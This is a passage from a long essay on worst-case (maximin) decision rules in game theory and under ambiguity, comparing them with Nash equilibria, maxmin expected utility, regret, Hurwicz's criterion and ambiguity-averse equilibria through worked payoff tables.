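The case for the equilibrium policy is that each player does better by abandoning their own worst-case policy if they expect the other to follow theirs. If Column expects Row to play Top three times in four, Left will earn Column 4.5 and Right 2.5, so Column will prefer Left. If Row expects Column to play Right three times in four, Top will earn Row 3.5 and Bottom 1.5, so Row will prefer Top. The two worst-case policies are therefore not an equilibrium. If both players switch, they play Top and Left, and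 Row gets 2, less than Row could have guaranteed.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the general point that if rationality prescribed a single policy for each player, and both could work out what it was, each would choose knowing the other's policy, so the prescribed policies would have to form an equilibrium. But the textbook adds that a game's only equilibrium need not be what rationality prescribes. Row has a reason to play an equilibrium policy only if Column will, and Column only if Row will. In a later paper, Aumann wrote that many people would find this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He thought that equilibrium does make sense if each player already knows, for some specified reason, what the others are doing. In this game, even that knowledge doesn't give Row a reason to play the equilibrium policy, because if Row knows that Column is tossing a coin,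 Row gets 3 from every policy.

The objection that the worst-case policies are unstable matters to someone predicting how both players will behave, but it matters much less to Row. If Column anticipates Row's worst-case policy and switches to Left, Column earns more, but Row still gets 3.

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and John Harsanyi took this puzzle seriously, though later writers disagree about who discussed which game. Tennenholtz, in *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2002), credits the table above to Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). Sorin, and separately Ismail in *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), trace the puzzle to Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), a paper mainly about zero-sum games. Their tables are not equivalent, but in both the equilibrium payoffs equal the security levels. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find another game of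 this kind in a 1964 paper by Harsanyi, who called such games "unprofitable".

According to Ismail, Harsanyi held in 1966 that players of these games should use their worst-case policies, while Aumann and Maschler said they didn't know what to recommend but leaned towards those policies too. By 1985, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote him, Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

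If Row thinks that Column will play Left with probability q, Row expects 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom. Unless q is exactly 1/2, the better of these is worth more than 3 and beats both the coin toss and the worst-case mix. So the best argument against playing safe in this game is that Row may know something about how Column will play. But if Row is wrong, Bottom can earn nothing.

Ismail also shows that adding a single action to a game can undermine the case for playing safe. He calls this action "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player gets 0 if they also use it and otherwise loses a small amount. If we add the trick to the table above as a third action for each player, each player's security level drops from 3 to 0, and only the trick guarantees 0. The coin-tossing equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the trick would get 0 instead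 of 3. Ismail proposes considering only the moves that the other player would gain by making. Row would then evaluate an agreement by the least that Row could get if Column either kept it or gained by breaking it. This rules out the trick, but Row now needs to know Column's utilities.

### How much of the equilibrium payoff a player can guarantee

Tennenholtz saw the puzzle as an opportunity for program designers. A designer whose program sends messages over a shared network can't assume that the other programs are rational, or even that they work. If the program could guarantee about as much utility as it would get in an equilibrium, the designer wouldn't have to assume anything about the other programs.

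Tennenholtz proves that a worst-case policy can guarantee a player's equilibrium utility in many games with two players and two actions each. The theorem requires that neither player has a dominated action, meaning one that another action always matches or beats, and that a player's two actions never give that player the same utility against a given action of the opponent's. If Row's worst-case policy mixes both actions, it guarantees Row the same expected utility as the equilibrium in which both players mix.

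A Column who wanted to minimise Row's payoff would have to make Row's two actions equally good, since Row would otherwise pick the better one and earn more. In a mixed equilibrium, Column also makes Row's two actions equally good, because otherwise Row wouldn't be willing to mix. Only one of Column's mixes has this effect, so Row earns exactly what it would earn against an enemy, even though Column isn't trying to lower Row's payoff.

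The theorem therefore offers limited reassurance, since the payoff you can guarantee may match only the worst equilibrium. Suppose that two people vote on which of them should lead a project, and both get nothing if they disagree. You get 10 if both vote for Ann and 1 if both vote for Ben. You can guarantee an expected payoff of 10/11 by voting for Ann with probability 1/11, and you get the same in the mixed equilibrium. But you would get more in either of the other two equilibria, where both vote for Ann or both vote for Ben.

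For games with many players, Tennenholtz asks what fraction of the equilibrium payoff a player can guarantee. Take a policy t and let the number n of other players grow. The policy is a C-competitive safety strategy if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{lowest equilibrium payoff against } n \text{ others}}{\text{amount that } t \text{ guarantees against } n \text{ others}}\;\le\;C$$

If C is 2, for example, the policy guarantees at least about half of the lowest equilibrium payoff when there are many players.

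His main example is a network with two lines. Each player sends one message and gets the speed of the chosen line divided by the number of players using it. The fast line has speed 1 and the slow line has speed α, where α is at least 1/2. With n players, there is an equilibrium in which they spread out until the lines are about equally good, and each player gets about (1 + α)/n.

A cautious player can choose the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line otherwise. Speed times probability is then the same for both lines, so hostile players do the most harm by splitting evenly between them. This leaves the cautious player with about 4α/((1 + α)n). The equilibrium payoff is (1 + α)²/(4α) times that amount. This factor is at most 9/8, when α is 1/2, so the cautious player can always count on at least about 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff.

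| Game | C | Share of the equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines, the slower at least half as fast | 9/8 | at least 8/9 |
| Two lines of any speed | 4/3 | at least 3/4 |
| Any number of lines, with an average speed at most k times the slowest | k | at least 1/k |
| First-price auction | e | at least 37 per cent |

For two lines of any speed, the cautious player always uses the fast line if the slow one is less than a third as fast. Otherwise, the player uses the same mix as before. These guarantees are high because players who crowd one line leave more room on the other, which limits the damage they can do.

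In the auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and these values are independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium with n bidders, each bids 1 − 1/n of their value. Tennenholtz takes the worst case to be that all the others bid their full value. The best bid is then the same as in equilibrium, and it earns at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what the equilibrium pays. But this guarantee relies on nobody bidding more than the item is worth to them. Tennenholtz rules such bids out because other bids dominate them, which depends on what the other bidders want. A bidder who cared only about hurting you could bid 1 every time and leave you with nothing.

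The two-player theorem fails when the worst-case policy is pure, as Tennenholtz shows with this table.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

In the only equilibrium, Column plays Left one time in five and Row expects 52. Row's worst-case policy is always to play Bottom, which guarantees only 50. The difference is small here, but it can easily be larger. If Row's utilities were 100 and 0 for Top and 99 and 1 for Bottom, with Column's unchanged, Row would expect 50 in equilibrium but could guarantee only 1.

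A Row player who follows the worst-case rule might still do very well in both games. If Column expects Row to play Bottom, Column prefers Left, which gives Column 200 instead of 90. Row then gets 60 in the first game and 99 in the second, which in each case is more than Row gets in equilibrium.

### When two cautious players both beat the equilibrium

Hargreaves Heap and Seven looked for games in which worst-case players do better than equilibrium players. In one of them, both players have the same three actions and there is only one equilibrium. The table shows the average payoff for each policy on the left against each type of opponent.

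| | Against an equilibrium player | Against a worst-case player |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium policy** | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| **Worst-case policy** | 5.75 | 6.125 |

If worst-case players and equilibrium players meet at random, the worst-case players earn more on average, however many there are of each. The worst-case policy also guarantees 5.5, while the equilibrium policy guarantees 2.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this against an argument they trace to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates anyone who doesn't behave as if maximising their own payoff.

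The equilibrium players in this comparison, however, keep using a policy that is a best reply to other equilibrium players, even when their opponent plays differently. The two worst-case policies do not form an equilibrium, so a player who recognised a worst-case opponent could earn more than 6.125. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply with another game, in which nobody can randomise.

| | A | B | C |
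|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 8, 7 |
| **B** | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| **C** | 7, 8 | 2, 9 | 1, 1 |

The worst-case action is A, because it never gives less than 4. Two players who choose A get 6 each, while the only equilibrium in pure policies, B against B, gives them 5 each. A player who adapts perfectly to an opponent choosing A will choose C and get 7, which is less than the 8 the worst-case player then gets.

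This example depends on the ban on randomising. The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes, but suppose they were utilities and the players could randomise. Worst-case players would then choose A and B with equal probability, which guarantees each of them an average of 4.5. Two such players would average exactly that, which is less than the 5 each would get in the equilibrium.

If both players have only two actions, two worst-case players can never both do better than they would in every equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that they can in some games where one player has at least three actions and the other at least two, and that this remains true after any small enough change to the payoffs. Such games are therefore not isolated cases, though the theorem doesn't establish how common they are. They also find that, among symmetric games with three ranked actions and no randomising,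 neither worst-case play nor equilibrium play does better on balance.

Hostile players do worse than cautious ones by this measure. Suppose each player chooses the policy that most limits what the other can earn, instead of protecting themselves. This is also the worst-case policy in a zero-sum game, but usually not in other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that both players do at least as well in every equilibrium as they would if both used this hostile policy.

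### Whether several opponents can coordinate

When you face several players, the worst-case rule treats them as a single opponent. Suppose you choose L or R, and two other players each choose H or T. You get 0 if you play L and they both play H, or if you play R and they both play T. Otherwise you get 1. To hurt you, the others have to choose the same letter and keep you from guessing which one.

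The other two players can hold you to 1/2 on average if they can toss a coin together in secret. They both play H if it lands heads and both play T if it lands tails, so you get 0 half the time whatever you do. You can guarantee that average by tossing a coin of your own.

Now suppose the others have to randomise separately. If they play H with probabilities a and b, L earns you 1 − ab and R earns you 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). To keep your payoff low, they need both ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) to be large. But the product of these two is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b). Since neither factor can exceed 1/4, the product is at most 1/16, so the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) is at most 1/4. If you know their probabilities, you can therefore earn at least 3/4. The others can hold you to 3/4 by each tossing a coin, but then they fail to match half the time.

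You still can't guarantee 3/4. If the others know that you are tossing a coin, they can both play H and hold you to 1/2 without randomising. So you get 1/2 if you commit first and 3/4 if they do. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because two players who randomise separately are not equivalent to one player with four actions.

This widens the gap between the guarantee and the equilibrium payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise separately, and you play a best reply to the others' policies. Every equilibrium of this game therefore pays you at least 3/4, even if both other players want you to lose, while the worst-case rule guarantees only 1/2.

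The gap grows with the number of opponents. Suppose there are ten, and you get 0 if you play L against ten Hs or R against ten Ts, and 1 otherwise. A coalition with a shared secret coin can still keep your expected payoff at 1/2. If they toss separate coins, your expected payoff rises to 1023/1024, because all ten coins rarely land the same way. Assuming the worst of ten people therefore means assuming that they are hostile and that they either act together or know your policy well enough to find the most damaging combination. Some game-playing programs use the same assumption when they search ahead in games with more than two players.

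The assumption that other agents will minimise your utility matters less in Tennenholtz's network, where they do the most harm by splitting evenly between the lines. A large number of people choosing at random would come close to an even split anyway.

### The security level as a threat

In a repeated game, players can use the security level to threaten each other. In the game with Top and Bottom, suppose Column always plays Left, and Row plays Top in three rounds out of every five and Bottom in the other two. Row averages (3 × 2 + 2 × 6)/5 = 3.6, and so does Column, which is more than the 3 each could guarantee. But in a single round, Row would rather play Bottom and take 6, and when Row plays Bottom, Column would rather play Right. Eilon (1973) concluded in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that in games that are not zero-sum, there may be policies with higher payoffs than the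 worst-case ones, but the players need restraint and co-operation to benefit from them.

If the game goes on indefinitely, the players can rely on a threat instead of restraint. They agree that if either breaks the schedule, the other will toss a coin in every later round. Each player's coin toss holds the other to 3. A player can gain at most 4 by cheating once, and then loses an average of 0.6 in every round that follows, so someone who cares about their long-run average will keep to the schedule.

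The folk theorem generalises this. As Sorin states it, the equilibrium payoffs of an endlessly repeated game are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if some pattern of joint play produces it on average. It is individually rational if it gives each player at least their punishment level, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player replies as well as possible.

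With two players, the punishment level equals the security level, by von Neumann's theorem. With more players, the punishment level may be higher. In the game with H and T, two punishers who randomise separately can threaten to push your payoff down only to 3/4. If they share a secret coin, they can threaten you with 1/2, and so hold you to agreements that you would otherwise refuse.

In such an equilibrium, each player knows that the others could hold them to the punishment level but would do so only in response to cheating, so nobody has to believe that the others are hostile. The threat must still be believable, and it may not be if punishing someone also hurts the punisher. It is believable in the game with Top and Bottom, since the threatened coin tosses are the equilibrium of a single round. Sorin cites work by Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and by Ariel Rubinstein that extends the theorem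 to perfect equilibria, in which it must be in the players' interest to carry out the punishment once someone has cheated.

In the infinitely repeated game with Top and Bottom, Row's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 3 to 4. If Row plays the worst-case mix in every round, it gets 3 whichever action Column takes, so Column can neither punish nor reward it.

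## Arguments from axioms and imagined cases

Theorems can show what a worst-case player gives up in a particular kind of game, but not whether the guarantee is worth the loss. People who argue about that usually propose axioms, which are general conditions that any sensible rule should meet, or imagine cases in which nobody would follow the worst-case rule. Much of the debate began in statistics, where the "other agent" is Nature.

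### Nature has nothing to gain

Wald admitted that Nature doesn't want to hurt the experimenter, but thought it might be reasonable to act as if it did. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in a survey of game theory for social scientists, explain that in a zero-sum game, Row's worst-case policy both has the best guarantee and is a best reply to the policy that Column has reason to use. Against Nature, a worst-case policy has only the best guarantee, because Nature has no reason to use any policy.

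| Utility | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 100 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule picks B here, even if randomising is allowed, and would still pick B if the 100 were a million and the 1s were 0.00001. Critics accept this advice when an enemy chooses the state, but find it absurd when nobody does. Luce and Raiffa themselves call the rule extremely conservative but don't conclude that it is wrong, and they say conservatism might make good sense in this setting.

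In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing options by regret instead, the gap between what an option earned and what the best option would have earned. A earns 1 less than B in state 1, and B earns 99 less than A in state 2. The largest possible regret is 1 for A and 99 for B, so a decider who wants to minimise it prefers A.

This fixes the example but creates a new problem.

| Utility | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
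|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **C** | 5 | 2 | 10 |

If only B and C are available, the largest regret is 6 for B and 8 for C, so the decider picks B. Adding A raises B's largest regret to 10, because A would have yielded 10 in state 1. The largest regret is 9 for A and still 8 for C, so the decider switches from B to C because of an option she doesn't take. Luce and Raiffa compare her to a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis when he has to say yes or no, but changes his diagnosis to "not tubercular" when he learns that he may also answer "undecided".

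### What the axioms rule out

The mathematician John Milnor compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy in *Games Against Nature* (1951). He published a version in 1954. Luce and Raiffa's list of axioms draws on Milnor but mainly follows the statistician Herman Chernoff. The table gives the conditions that matter most here. Its last column is for a decision-maker who treats all states as equally likely and maximises expected utility.

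| Condition | Worst-case rule | Regret rule | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra option never makes a rejected option acceptable | meets | fails | meets |
| Any random choice between acceptable options is acceptable | meets | meets | meets |
| Relabelling the states changes nothing | meets | meets | meets |
| Merging states with identical payoffs changes nothing | meets | meets | fails |
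| A bonus that depends only on the state changes nothing | fails | meets | meets |

The worst-case rule also ranks an option above any other that is worse in every state, as Milnor required. Luce and Raiffa ask for something stronger, which the rule meets only if one adds the cautious tie-breaker described earlier and first discards every option that another always at least matches and sometimes beats.

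The amended rule violates another of Milnor's conditions, continuity. As Maskin states it, if a rule accepts an option in each of a series of problems whose utilities approach those of a final problem, it should accept the option in the final problem too. Suppose A gives 0 in one state and 1 in another, while B gives −0.01 and 2. The worst-case rule picks A, and still does if B's −0.01 is changed to −0.0001. When that figure reaches 0, B is as good as A in the first state and better in the second, so the amended rule rejects A.

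The plain rule fails only one of Milnor's conditions, the one about bonuses. In the stag hunt, suppose an insurer pays a hunter 4 whenever her partner hunts hare, whatever she does herself. Hunting stag now gives her 4 whatever her partner does, while hunting hare gives her 3 if her partner hunts stag and 7 if he hunts hare. Under the worst-case rule, she would hunt hare without the insurance and stag with it. But the insurance doesn't change what she gains or loses by switching. Stag is still better by 1 if her partner hunts stag, and hare is still better by 3 if he hunts hare.

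Her switch makes sense if her partner is an enemy. Before she had insurance, an enemy would have hunted hare to hurt her. Hunting hare now triggers the payout, so he will hunt stag instead, and she should then hunt stag too. A partner who doesn't care about her payoffs won't change what he hunts because of her insurance, so it gives her no reason to switch.

Luce and Raiffa report a theorem that if a rule meets this condition and several milder ones, then every option the rule accepts maximises expected utility for some fixed probabilities of the states. If the rule also meets the relabelling condition, these probabilities must be equal. So anyone who accepts all these conditions is committed to using probabilities.

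Defenders of the worst-case rule reply that someone who knows nothing about the states should accept the merging condition. Suppose A gives 6 in state 1 and 2 in each of states 2, 3 and 4, while B gives 0 in state 1 and 5 in each of the others. With equal probabilities, A averages 3 and B averages 3.75. But each option gives the same payoff in states 2, 3 and 4, and if we count those as one state, A averages 4 and B averages 2.5. The worst-case rule ranks A above B either way. The equal-probability rule therefore depends on how we count states, just as comparing next-worst cases does.

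The axioms don't refute the worst-case rule. Its recommendations don't depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities, but they can change when we add bonuses that should matter only if someone hostile is choosing which possibility occurs.

### The job in Chicago

The best-known imagined case comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). Harsanyi was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who had people use maximin, the worst-case rule, to choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it. In Harsanyi's case, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there the next day. The worst that can happen if you take the New York job is that you have a bad job, whereas if you take the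 Chicago job you could die in a plane crash. Under maximin, you should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the other job.

Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He argues that it is irrational to let a very unlikely event determine your behaviour "regardless of how little probability you are willing to assign" to it. He grants that maximin is sometimes reasonable to follow, but only when it yields about as much expected utility as maximising expected utility would. That may be why he could recommend worst-case policies in 1966 for games whose equilibria give players only their security level.

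The example works only if your chance of dying soon from any other cause is zero, which Harsanyi assumes in brackets. Otherwise, both jobs have the same worst outcome and the rule ranks them equally.

A defender can also reply that Wald never meant the rule for such cases. The economist Rothe quotes Wald's 1950 claim that a minimax solution seems reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Airlines and regulators know roughly how often planes crash, so the choice of whether to fly does not meet that condition. Harsanyi has shown that it is foolish to ignore good probabilities, but he has not shown what to do when there are none.

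However, this reply defends the rule by narrowing the range of cases it applies to. People usually know something about how others will behave, even if they can't give exact probabilities. A rule for dealing with other people should be able to use this partial knowledge, and the plain worst-case rule can't.

### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward a rule that can. Economists call it maxmin expected utility, or MMEU. The decider has a set C of probability distributions over the states instead of a single one, and chooses the policy p that maximises the lowest expected utility in the set:

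$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\pi\in C}\ \sum_{s}\pi(s)\,U(p,s)$$

This is the worst-case rule if C contains every distribution, and ordinary expected utility if C contains only one. In a game, the states are the other players' choices, and C represents the decider's ambiguity about them.

The rule gives a sensible answer in Harsanyi's flight example. Suppose you think the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million. Under the rule, you assume it is one in a million, and you go to Chicago if the better job matters more to you than avoiding that chance of dying.

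Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened an axiom called independence. If you are indifferent between two prospects, independence requires you to remain indifferent after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, and one ticket pays $1 on heads while another pays $1 on tails. Under MMEU, both tickets are worth 40 cents. Mixing each half and half with a tails ticket leaves the tails ticket unchanged, but turns the heads ticket into one that pays 50 cents for certain. An MMEU agent therefore prefers the mixed heads ticket, which violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the agent to remain indifferent only when the third prospect pays the same in every state, because such a prospect can't offset any risk.

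MMEU accounts for a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely, so no single probability distribution fits both. MMEU fits both if the set includes every possible proportion, because it ranks the bets by their lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

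The rule can also explain why people sometimes refuse both sides of a trade. With the coin above, an MMEU agent will pay up to 40 cents for a heads ticket but won't sell one for less than 60. Rothe cites work by James Dow and Sérgio Werlang that uses this to explain why an investor may neither buy an asset nor bet against it over a range of prices.

The preferences may still be unwise. The advice also depends heavily on which distributions the agent puts in the set, and the theory doesn't specify which to include.

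### Soares's drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty* (another name for ambiguity), Soares (2014) argues against MMEU as a rule for ideal reasoners. His main example is a game with two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. You face one box, but don't know which, and must choose a drawer.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
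| **Box 2** | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

Soares assumes that you have a definite probability for each gamble but none for the boxes. The lowest expected payoff is $3 for A and $2 for B, so an agent following MMEU takes A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Most people would take B. Soares concludes that MMEU doesn't provide the caution it is meant to, because it assumes the worst only where you have no definite probabilities. Where you do have them, it accepts the same risks as expected-utility maximisation.

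The example is shocking because MMEU chooses a likely $1,000 loss, but that choice depends on treating dollars as utility. If each lost dollar counts double, A is worth about −987 in Box 1 and −985 in Box 2, and MMEU selects B. Soares recommends the same adjustment to expected-utility maximisers. His example is a choice between a sure $100 and a roll of a thousand-sided die that costs $898 on a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The die pays slightly more on average, but he would take the sure $100 because the risk of losing $898 outweighs the chance of an extra dollar. If the same numbers were utilities, he would choose the die "in a heartbeat". By that standard, if the numbers in the drawers are utilities, a 99 per cent chance of losing is no objection to drawer A.

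An expected-utility maximiser who knew she faced Box 1 and cared only about average dollars would take drawer A as well. So we can learn little about MMEU from the large loss.

A problem remains even without this. If the boxes are equally likely, A is worth 4 on average and B is worth 6, so MMEU gives up 2 on average to raise the lower of two expectations from 2 to 3. A is better than B by 1 in Box 1 and worse by 5 in Box 2, so A has the higher expected value only if the chance of Box 1 is above 5/6. An agent who follows MMEU and has no view about the boxes therefore acts as if she were fairly sure of Box 1, the worse one.

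How serious this is depends on the set of probabilities. If the agent thinks the chance of Box 1 is between 40 and 60 per cent, the lowest expected value is 3.8 for A and 5.2 for B, so MMEU takes B. It takes A only if the set includes probabilities above 5/6. Someone who can't rule those out may not find the choice of A so strange.

Soares's deeper complaint is that nothing justifies treating one part of your ignorance as if an enemy controlled it. When you do face an enemy, he says, you should work out what the enemy controls and defend yourself there, which an expected-utility maximiser will do without a special rule. Elsewhere you should act on the probabilities. He does accept MMEU as a rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident and to get less from each extra dollar. He also thinks that refusing bets by default is good advice, since the person offering one usually knows something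 you don't. A reader of his essay pointed out that if someone tosses a coin and looks at it without showing you, you can reasonably put the chance of heads at one half, but you would be foolish to let them choose which side of a bet to take.

### A bet that a worst-case player need not refuse

Soares ends by asking the MMEU agent, "Why ain't you rich?" He imagines that they were given the same offers, and that he accepted bets on a coin while the agent kept refusing them.

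Suppose a coin lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time and you don't know which. For 50 cents you can bet on either side, and you receive $1.10 if you are right. If you bet on heads and the chance of heads is 40 per cent, you expect 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −$0.06. If you bet on tails, the worst-case expectation is also −$0.06. Under MMEU, it seems you should refuse both bets. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the two biases equally likely expects to gain 5 cents from either.

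But you can toss a fair coin of your own to decide which side to bet on. You will then be right half the time whatever the bias, so your expected gain is 0.5 × $1.10 − $0.50 = $0.05. An MMEU agent who can randomise should therefore take the bet. Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 about Ellsberg's urns. The toss works because buying both bets together costs $1 and always pays $1.10, and tossing gives you half of that $0.10 gain on average.

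The refusal therefore makes sense only against an opponent who picks the bias after learning how your coin landed, such as a bookmaker who hears your choice and then picks one of two coins.

Choosing at random also answers a harder example from Soares, in which a tennis match has already finished and you are sure that the chance that Anabel won is either 0 or 100 per cent, but you can't tell which. He points out that an MMEU agent would refuse to bet on either player even at a billion to one. That is true of each bet taken alone, but an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the bets has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whichever player won the match.

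Randomising solves the problem for MMEU only if the agent evaluates a whole policy and then carries it out. Once your own coin has landed heads, you hold a bet on heads, and its worst expectation is −$0.06. If you apply MMEU again at that moment, you will want to cancel the bet and will pay up to 6 cents to do so. An expected-utility maximiser would not want to cancel, because betting on heads was worth 5 cents to her all along.

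### Whether the defence lasts forever

Soares also says that MMEU agents have to "play defensively forever", however favourable their environment is. Whether they do depends on how they learn. Suppose the same coin is tossed repeatedly, and the agent starts with a set of distributions in which the chance that it is the 60 per cent coin ranges from 10 to 90 per cent, and updates each by Bayes' rule. At first she refuses to bet on heads, because her lowest probability of heads is 42 per cent and she needs more than 45.5. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once she has seen four more heads than tails, she will bet on heads without needing to randomise.

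But if her set ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, she never learns. A distribution that gives the 40 per cent coin a probability of 100 per cent will still do so however many heads come up, and it is always the worst case for a bet on heads. Soares's charge is right about this agent. She could avoid the problem by dropping distributions whose predictions have been poor, but then she needs a rule for when to drop them.

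### Turning suspicion down

Some critics think suspicion is sometimes justified but find the worst-case rule too crude, because it offers no good way to be only somewhat suspicious. Economists and others have proposed several ways of doing so.

The oldest is due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he set it out in a series of short notes in 1951, taking his axioms from a paper by Chernoff. He gives each option the score

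$$\alpha\times\text{worst outcome}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{best outcome}$$

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism. In the stag hunt, stag scores 4(1 − α) and hare scores 3, so a hunter with α below 1/4 hunts stag. Luce and Raiffa suggest a way to find your own α. Consider a prospect that gives either 0 or 1, with no probabilities, and ask what sure amount you would accept instead. If the answer is 3/8, your α is 5/8.

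One objection is that the score ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. An option that gives 0 in one state and 1 in ninety-nine others gets the same score as one that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the rest. But Kenneth Arrow, building on Hurwicz's work, proved that any rule that meets the relabelling and merging conditions, and a few others, can consider only the best and worst outcome of each option. If the other ninety-nine states seem to matter, you probably think they are more likely together than the first one alone, so you aren't completely ignorant.

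Hurwicz's rule can also favour a fixed choice over randomising. In matching pennies, always showing heads scores 1 − α and tossing a coin scores 1/2, so a player with α below 1/2 prefers to always show the same side, even though an opponent who learned of this could win every time. Letting several rules vote doesn't help either, because the majorities can form a cycle. In an example from Luce and Raiffa with three options, the worst-case rule, Hurwicz's rule and the equal-probability rule vote by majority for the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

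A second approach gives probability ε to the other player being hostile and uses the decider's ordinary forecast with probability 1 − ε. If a partner who isn't hostile hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, hunting stag is worth (1 − ε) × 0.9 × 4, or 3.6(1 − ε), and beats hare as long as ε is below 1/6. This is a form of MMEU in which C contains every mixture of the forecast, with weight 1 − ε, and any distribution, with weight ε. If the forecast treats the two boxes in Soares's game as equally likely, the decider takes drawer A only if ε is above 2/3.

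An expected-utility maximiser can treat ε as an ordinary probability that a partner is hostile and revise it with experience. Suppose a hunter starts with ε at 10 per cent and expects a hostile partner always to hunt hare. If her partner hunts hare once, ε rises to about 53 per cent, and she should stop hunting stag. If he hunts stag once, ε falls to zero.

The weakness of this approach is that it still assigns probability ε to the worst outcome other agents could cause, however remote. If ε is 1 per cent and other drivers are among the agents you worry about, the approach treats crossing the road as carrying a 1 per cent chance of death.

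Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, discuss a rule that takes more account of how likely each outcome is. If outcome x has probability q(x) and utility U(x), the value of the prospect is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{x} q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

This is close to the lowest utility when β is a large negative number, the ordinary average when β is near 0, and the highest utility when β is large and positive. In the stag hunt with a partner who hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, hare becomes the better choice once β falls below about −0.5. At β = −0.5, an outcome with a utility 20 lower than the others is weighted at about 22,000 times its probability. A one-in-ten-million chance of such a disaster hardly matters, but the same chance of one twice as bad would dominate the decision.

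Ortega and Lee also describe an imaginary adversary whose strength is adjustable. They prove that an agent who maximises expected utility minus a penalty for departing from some default policy acts as if playing against an adversary who subtracts utility from her options after seeing her probabilities. The adversary also faces a penalty, which grows exponentially with the amounts subtracted, and subtracts most from the options whose probabilities she has raised most relative to the default. She protects herself by spreading her choices. If the adversary's penalty is steep, the adversary can do little and she almost maximises expected utility. If it is mild, she stays close to the default, which may be a uniform policy.

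### Equilibrium with a little distrust

These rules treat the other player's behaviour as given. Dow and Werlang in 1994, and others around the same time, instead looked for equilibria between players who are averse to ambiguity. Such a player's probabilities may add up to less than 1. A hunter might give 0.8 to her partner hunting stag and 0.1 to his hunting hare. When she considers hunting stag, she treats the missing 0.1 as if it were also probability that he hunts hare, so stag is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

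Rothe separates rational opponents from others. Each player believes that the opponent is irrational with probability ε, and evaluates a policy by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{payoff against a rational opponent}+\varepsilon\times\text{the least the policy can bring}$$

The rational opponent reasons in the same way, and an equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best by this measure. Rothe proves that an equilibrium exists for every ε. It is a Nash equilibrium when ε is 0, and in two-player zero-sum games it is a Nash equilibrium for any ε. In the stag hunt, both players hunting hare is always an equilibrium, but both hunting stag is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/4.

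Rothe's justification doesn't require hostility, because an irrational player might do the most damaging thing by accident. Without a theory of how irrational people behave, a player who dislikes ambiguity can't dismiss that possibility. One of his examples is a good argument for some suspicion.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | −99, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with Left whatever Row does, so Row plays Top if Row trusts Column to be rational. If ε is Row's doubt about Column's rationality, Top is worth 1 − 100ε and Bottom is worth 0, so Row should play Bottom when ε exceeds 1 per cent. In the earlier game, where the worst-case rule made Row toss a coin between R1 and R2, R2 remains better until ε reaches 1/2. The same amount of distrust can therefore justify caution in one game and not in another, but the plain worst-case rule does not distinguish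 between these cases.

All these rules require someone to choose a number, and some also require a forecast. A player with no experience of the other players has little basis for either, and the worst-case rule at least doesn't require them.

### Moves that nobody listed

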